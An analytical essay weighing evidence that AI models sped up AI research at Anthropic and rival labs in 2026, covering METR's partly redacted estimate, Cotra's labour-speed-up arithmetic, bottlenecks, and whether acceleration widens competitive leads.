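The evidence outsiders can see is mostly a trend line. Anthropic computes its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, called AECI, which includes its internal models. METR estimates that AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

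The interval is too narrow. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that it covers only the error in each model's score and not the choice of which models to include. Other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and at 1.1 there would be hardly any acceleration to explain. METR said that most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well.

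METR also relied on evidence that it could not publish. Anthropic, which had the right to remove non-public information, redacted most of what METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. METR acknowledged that readers have to trust its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

There are some reasons to trust METR's estimate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, so it was not confirming what it already believed. Anthropic's own estimates were close to METR's. Its public position in August was that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version of the same document put the central estimate just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators.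 In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed little catastrophic risk, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

METR guesses that AI causes about 80% of the current speed-up, but says this is substantially uncertain. It is confident that faster growth in training computation is not the cause. It thinks other factors probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began. One researcher at Anthropic said hiring was probably the biggest factor, and the staff had no consensus on how much of the speed-up came from AI.

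### Whether Anthropic was only catching up

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread begun in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist proposed a rival explanation that does not require automated research. Progress at the frontier on Epoch's index had already doubled in pace in 2024, around when reasoning models arrived, but that speedup came from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models did not start improving faster until late 2025, when their pace rose by a similar factor. The frontier as a whole had not sped up twice. Perhaps Anthropic had simply got the full benefit of training models to reason a year after OpenAI did.

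Epoch's public scores fit this fairly well. Between August 2025 and August 2026, Anthropic's best score rose by about 18 points and OpenAI's by about 12, which took Anthropic from 5.6 points behind OpenAI to 0.8 points ahead. Anthropic improved faster that year, but most of its extra gain closed the gap with OpenAI. A follower that copies a successful method can show the same gains as a developer whose AI has started to speed up its research.

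METR got a lower figure, 1.4, when it included models from all developers. Bot Mutiny reports METR's two possible explanations for the difference. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its progress since then look faster than it was, and 1.4 would probably be more accurate. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. In that case, the rivals' scores would overstate their models' abilities, and including them could hide some of the real acceleration.

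Both of METR's interpretations attribute the difference between the two numbers to a problem with the scores. They don't support reading the numbers as a speed-up of 1.9 at Anthropic and 1.4 in the industry, which would mean that Anthropic was keeping some of the benefit to itself. METR also did not study the other companies from the inside.

The shape of Anthropic's trend is disputed too. Mowshowitz concedes that one could argue from the public models alone for a single jump at Mythos Preview and an otherwise unchanged pace, but thinks the scores of the unreleased models rule this out. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggests that the jump may reflect a larger model and prove temporary. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) had Claude refit METR's chart in several ways and found that a jump at Mythos Preview followed by a slope about 1.6 times as steep fits the data quite well. dprkay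 warns, however, that the error bars are so wide that the pattern might be noise that happens to match people's expectations.

If Anthropic was only catching up, it should have slowed to its rivals' pace after drawing level, but the frontier rose faster from September 2026, led by Anthropic's releases. This evidence comes from only two or three models, but it counts somewhat against the idea that late reasoning training explains everything. METR's redacted evidence presumably does too, since METR had it when it attributed most of the current speed-up to AI.

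### How much of the research AI does

Anthropic and OpenAI have each published figures on what their models do in the companies' own research. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposed tracking how much of its research and development AI performs. On September 17, Campbell (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* that the share Claude "leads" had risen from below 1% in February to 26% in August.

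The Chinese technology site IT之家 (IT Home) describes the method in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic collected about 15,000 research tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into a tree of 542 categories. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated how automated it was on a scale that Epoch AI devised. At the "leads" level, the AI does most of a task from high-level instructions and people only supervise. Claude at least collaborated on over 90% of the work, but did none of it fully autonomously.

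Using a company's own model to judge that model's importance to the company is not ideal. The rise from under 1% to 26% is also probably steeper than the underlying change, because a task counts only once the model goes from collaborating to leading. If many tasks were just below that threshold in February, a modest improvement could have moved them all across it.

In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI instead measured how often its agents succeeded. It estimated that in October they completed, unaided, 46% of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. The average therefore depends heavily on which tasks researchers hand over, and they probably hand over harder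 ones as the agents improve. If so, the doubling since March understates the improvement.

Results on narrower tests have improved even faster. In one of Anthropic's internal tests, each new model tries to make a piece of training code run faster. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview about 52 times as fast in April 2026. On the hardest and least clearly specified coding tasks, Claude's success rate rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76%.

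None of these figures measures how much faster research has become. If the tasks Claude leads had taken up 26% of staff time and now took none, while other work went on as before, staff would get through about 1.35 times as much. The gain could be larger if Claude also speeds up tasks it only collaborates on, or smaller if supervising it takes a lot of time.

### Cotra's calculation

A developer that doubles its overall pace must have sped up its researchers by much more than a factor of two. Ajeya Cotra explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), working backward from METR's estimate in three steps. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

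The starting point is that a model's capability depends on the amount of computation used to train it and on how efficiently the developer uses that computation. Better methods improve only the efficiency. If growth in training computation has not sped up, better methods must supply all the extra progress:

required speed-up of methods = 1 + 1 / (share of ordinary progress that comes from methods)

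To double total progress, methods have to improve 2.5 times as fast if they normally supply two thirds of it, or three times as fast if they supply half. Cotra gets the same range, 2.5 to 3, but widens it to 2 to 3 because the overall speed-up and AI's part in it are both uncertain.

The next step concerns the researchers themselves. To find better methods they need computing power for experiments as well as time to think and write code. Cotra assumes that the two matter about equally and uses a standard formula from economics, the Cobb–Douglas function:

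speed-up of methods = (speed-up of labour)^0.5 × (extra experiment computing power)^0.5

Without extra computing power, the speed-up of labour has to be the square of the speed-up of methods, which gives a range of four to nine times.

Finally, researchers use up the easiest ideas first, and at double speed they use them up sooner. Growth in staff and chips used to compensate for this, but a company can't suddenly double how fast it hires, so AI's contribution has to keep growing just to hold the new pace. Cotra thinks that after several months of faster progress, labour may need to be sped up about tenfold. Each researcher would then have to get ten days' work done in a day, including the reading, thinking and meetings. Having ten times as many researchers would not be equivalent, because they would get in each other's way.

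If Cotra is right, Anthropic's methods were improving about as fast in October 2026 as those of OpenBrain, the fictional company in *AI 2027* that reaches a threefold speed-up in early 2027.

Four months earlier, Thomas Kwa, also of METR, had made a lower estimate, expecting overall progress to double at a labour speed-up of about 3.5 (Kwa 2026). He applied a labour exponent of 0.55, taken from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, directly to overall progress. The table shows that the choice of exponent matters less than Cotra's first step, which separates methods from training computation.

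| Required speed-up of methods | Labour speed-up with exponent 0.5 | Labour speed-up with exponent 0.55 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| 2.5 | 6.3 | 5.3 |
| 3 | 9.0 | 7.4 |

### Whether researchers are really ten times faster

Kwa also estimated how much AI had sped up Anthropic's researchers. In the second quarter of 2026, each contributor produced eight times as much code per day as before AI agents. If coding used to take half a researcher's time and AI helped with nothing else, the same kind of formula gives a labour speed-up of the square root of eight, or about 2.8. The result barely changes if coding and other work are somewhat better or worse substitutes for each other than the formula assumes.

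In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic says that eight times as many lines of code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. AI may use more lines to do the same job, and researchers now ask for tools that nobody would have bothered to write by hand. Allowing for such problems, Kwa settled on a figure of about 2.5, though he noted that it would be higher if AI also helped with work other than coding.

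With a labour speed-up of 2.8, Cotra's first two steps give an overall speed-up of 1.3 to 1.5. This is within the range that would not surprise METR, but well below 2. Either AI's effect on researchers became several times larger between the spring and October, or something other than AI contributed more than METR thinks, or the formulas are wrong.

The evidence for the first possibility is weak. In informal Slack polls in October, Anthropic's staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster on average. Cotra finds this surprisingly close to the figure of ten. METR treats the polls as very loose evidence, and people have badly misjudged how much AI speeds them up before. In a METR trial in early 2025, programmers believed AI had sped them up by about 20% when it had slowed them down by about as much.

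People also tend to report more speed than value. When METR (2026) surveyed technical workers in the spring, the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI, but put the increase in the value of the work at between 1.4 and 2 times. In March, staff at Anthropic had reported a fourfold gain in productivity. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research proposed a stricter test, which was whether the company would be just as happy if its technical staff lost all AI help but got four hours' work done in every hour. Redwood thought it very unlikely that Anthropic's AI was worth that much. By that standard, a tenfold gain seven months after the survey would be extraordinary.

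### What could hold the feedback back

Chips are the most obvious limit. One researcher METR interviewed recalled that some experiments never happened because writing the code could take a day or two. With AI, the staff try far more ideas, but each experiment still needs computing power. Once the code takes only an afternoon to write, waiting for that computing power becomes the slow part.

Cotra's formula includes this limit in a mild form. Speeding up labour a hundredfold would still make methods improve ten times as fast, however scarce chips were. If research instead needs labour and experiments in nearly fixed proportions, extra labour soon stops helping. In Kwa's model, if a researcher spent half their time on coding and could not substitute coding for other work, infinitely fast coding would only double their output. Kwa rejects this extreme for coding because the amount of code rose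 eightfold, which would then have been impossible. Nobody has published a similar check for experiments.

Computing power is also growing. Kwa estimates that it grows about threefold a year, which by itself would multiply the effective input to research by about 1.6 annually. This eases the limit on feedback most for developers who are already rich, because they can buy the chips.

A burst of progress could also fade as new ideas get harder to find. According to Cotra, the faster pace will last only if AI's help keeps growing. If the next few models speed researchers up only slightly more than current ones do, progress could slow toward its old rate even as AI does more of the work.

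AI's help may also be concentrated on the parts of research that are easiest to check. Anthropic wrote in April that the acceleration was "concentrated in engineering execution rather than research judgment". The same month, Epoch AI found that since reasoning models arrived, progress had sped up on three of its four measures, all three heavy in mathematics and programming. It found no speed-up on the fourth, WeirdML, where a model gets five attempts at an unfamiliar machine-learning problem and no outside tools. WeirdML is only one test, but it resembles research more than most benchmarks do.

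*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding, so outsiders can't tell whether METR found evidence that the limits are distant or only a lack of evidence that they are near. METR also says AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, although researchers described "signs of life".

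Forecasters draw very different conclusions from this. Mowshowitz writes that a naive extrapolation puts AI that fully improves itself less than a year away. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which Dwarkesh Patel published in November 2026, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median date of 2040 for full automation. A doubled pace in 2026 is compatible with that longer forecast, because the last tasks to automate may be much harder than the first. Erdil also put the chance of an intelligence explosion producing AI better than any human expert before 2029 at about 20%, which is high for one of the debate's sceptics to give for a period of about two years.

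### Faster progress is not the same as a growing lead

Cotra warns that the acceleration could compound, as better AI speeds up the research that produces still better AI. This can happen at every company at once without widening any company's lead.

Suppose a leader gains 15 ECI points a year, a follower is three months (3.75 points) behind, and AI then doubles the pace of research. The table shows the situation a year after the leader speeds up.

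| Who speeds up | Capability gap a year later | Lag a year later |
|---|---|---|
| Both, on the same day | 3.75 points | 1.5 months |
| Both, the follower three months later | 7.5 points | 3 months |
| Only the leader | 18.75 points | 7.5 months |

The leader's progress is spectacular in all three cases, so METR's estimate for Anthropic can't tell them apart.

The middle row shows what we would expect if each developer speeds up once it reaches a certain level of capability, whether with its own model or one it can rent. The lag stays the same, but the gap in points doubles and then stops growing.

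Chinese models looked much like this in December 2026. They lagged the frontier by about three months, and that lag was worth twice as many points as in the summer. But the middle and bottom rows are identical for the first three months, when only the leader has sped up, and the frontier had been rising faster only since September. If the middle row describes Chinese developers, their best models should start improving at the frontier's faster pace in early 2027.

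### Three American companies

Export controls don't complicate a comparison among the American leaders. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all have large numbers of chips and strong models of their own. If the gains from automated research were large and went mainly to whoever was slightly ahead, one of the three should have started to pull away.

In early December, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were within three points of one another on the Artificial Analysis index. Anthropic and OpenAI had been one point apart in late October, and Google had since narrowed its gap from eight points to three. Over the same weeks, the best Chinese model fell from 12 points behind the leader to 18.

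So whatever is speeding up Anthropic has not put it too far ahead for its American rivals to catch up. OpenAI's agents doubled their success rate on research tasks during the same months, which suggests that at least two of the three were getting similar help. Anthropic doesn't seem to regard its lead as safe. According to Tom's Hardware, the company said it would slow down only if rivals near the frontier verifiably did the same, because a halt by one company would merely change who leads.

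The comparison is a weaker test of compounding than it looks, because the three companies are so close. In the simple gap model, the extra progress from feedback is proportional to the size of the lead. If feedback were strong enough to compound, at 1.0 against a catch-up rate of 0.8, a company three ECI points ahead of an otherwise equal rival would extend its lead by only 0.6 points in the first year, a tenth of the smallest detectable change. Companies that start level would therefore stay nearly level for a long time, even if being ahead speeds up progress.

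Released models may also understate a developer's lead. One of the three could be well ahead in-house but choose, because of cost or safety, to release a model only slightly better than its rivals'.

The gap between American and Chinese developers is larger, so compounding would have more to act on, but it would also be harder to recognize. Chinese developers have fewer chips to run research agents on, and less chance to hire people who know how the American companies use theirs. Automated research could therefore be helping a group of American companies together, with ideas and staff moving among them and only slowly reaching others. The figures fit that explanation, but they fit a difference in release dates and a change of tests about as well. Amazon doesn't fit that explanation well, because it is American and has many chips but is still about six months behind.

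### How followers share the gain

The simplest way for a follower to benefit from a leader's research assistant is to pay for it. Claude and GPT models write and debug training code for anyone with an account, including people building competing models. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) concluded from METR's tests that released models are getting better at such work, and added that the skills are getting harder to measure.

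Followers do have to wait for new models. Anthropic's staff had a version of Mythos Preview 105 days before the public got Fable 5, a model of the same class. If Mythos Preview had doubled the pace of Anthropic's research during those days while everyone else continued at the old pace, Anthropic would have gained three and a half months of progress, or a little over four ECI points. The advantage would have stopped growing once rivals could use Fable 5. The true effect was surely smaller, because rivals already had other good models and one new model probably did not double the pace of research by itself.

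Later models renew the head start, but they don't add to the lag in months if the delay stays the same. If a developer never sold a model that doubled its own pace, and rivals had nothing comparable, its lead would grow by 15 points a year. That change would be large enough to detect after about five months.

Access to the same model doesn't give everyone the same benefit, because running it costs money. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices in October, or about $600,000 over 250 working days. That is at least three times the pay of a junior researcher at DeepSeek. OpenAI doesn't pay list prices for its own models. dprkay supposes that the real cost may be about a tenth, in which case OpenAI spends $60,000 on what a rival would have to buy for $600,000. Followers can save money by running open-weight models on their own chips, but those models are months behind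 and the chips are scarce.

Mowshowitz quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford on a related advantage. Wildeford says AI companies apply something like 10,000 times as much computing power to their models as ordinary users can, so they could do far more even with an identical model. The number is obviously rough, and it compares AI companies with ordinary users, not with rival developers. But it is a reason to expect that public access to a model gives outsiders only part of the gain.

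Followers also need to know how to use the tools. A company that has spent a year learning which research tasks to give agents, how to check the results and where the agents go wrong has knowledge that others can't get just by subscribing to the same tools. Anthropic evidently considers such knowledge valuable. It told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the company, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details could show other laboratories how to go faster.

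This reason is plausible, although any company might give it to hide unflattering details, and Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public. It suggests that other companies could copy part of the speed-up. If Anthropic's advantage came entirely from its chips and unreleased models, a description of its methods would be little use to anyone else. Secrecy therefore keeps rivals from copying that part, as it did with unpublished training methods after GPT-4, but researchers who change jobs will presumably take some of what they know with them, as they did then.

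Withheld models and secret methods would also hide a growing lead from outsiders. The public learned how fast Anthropic's internal models were improving only because the company gave METR access, and METR notes that its willingness to criticize redactions could affect its future access to companies. Anthropic has said it plans to embed evaluators from several outside organizations, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessors. If these evaluators could publish how far the best internal model is ahead of the best public one, outsiders could see a lead growing without learning how to copy it.
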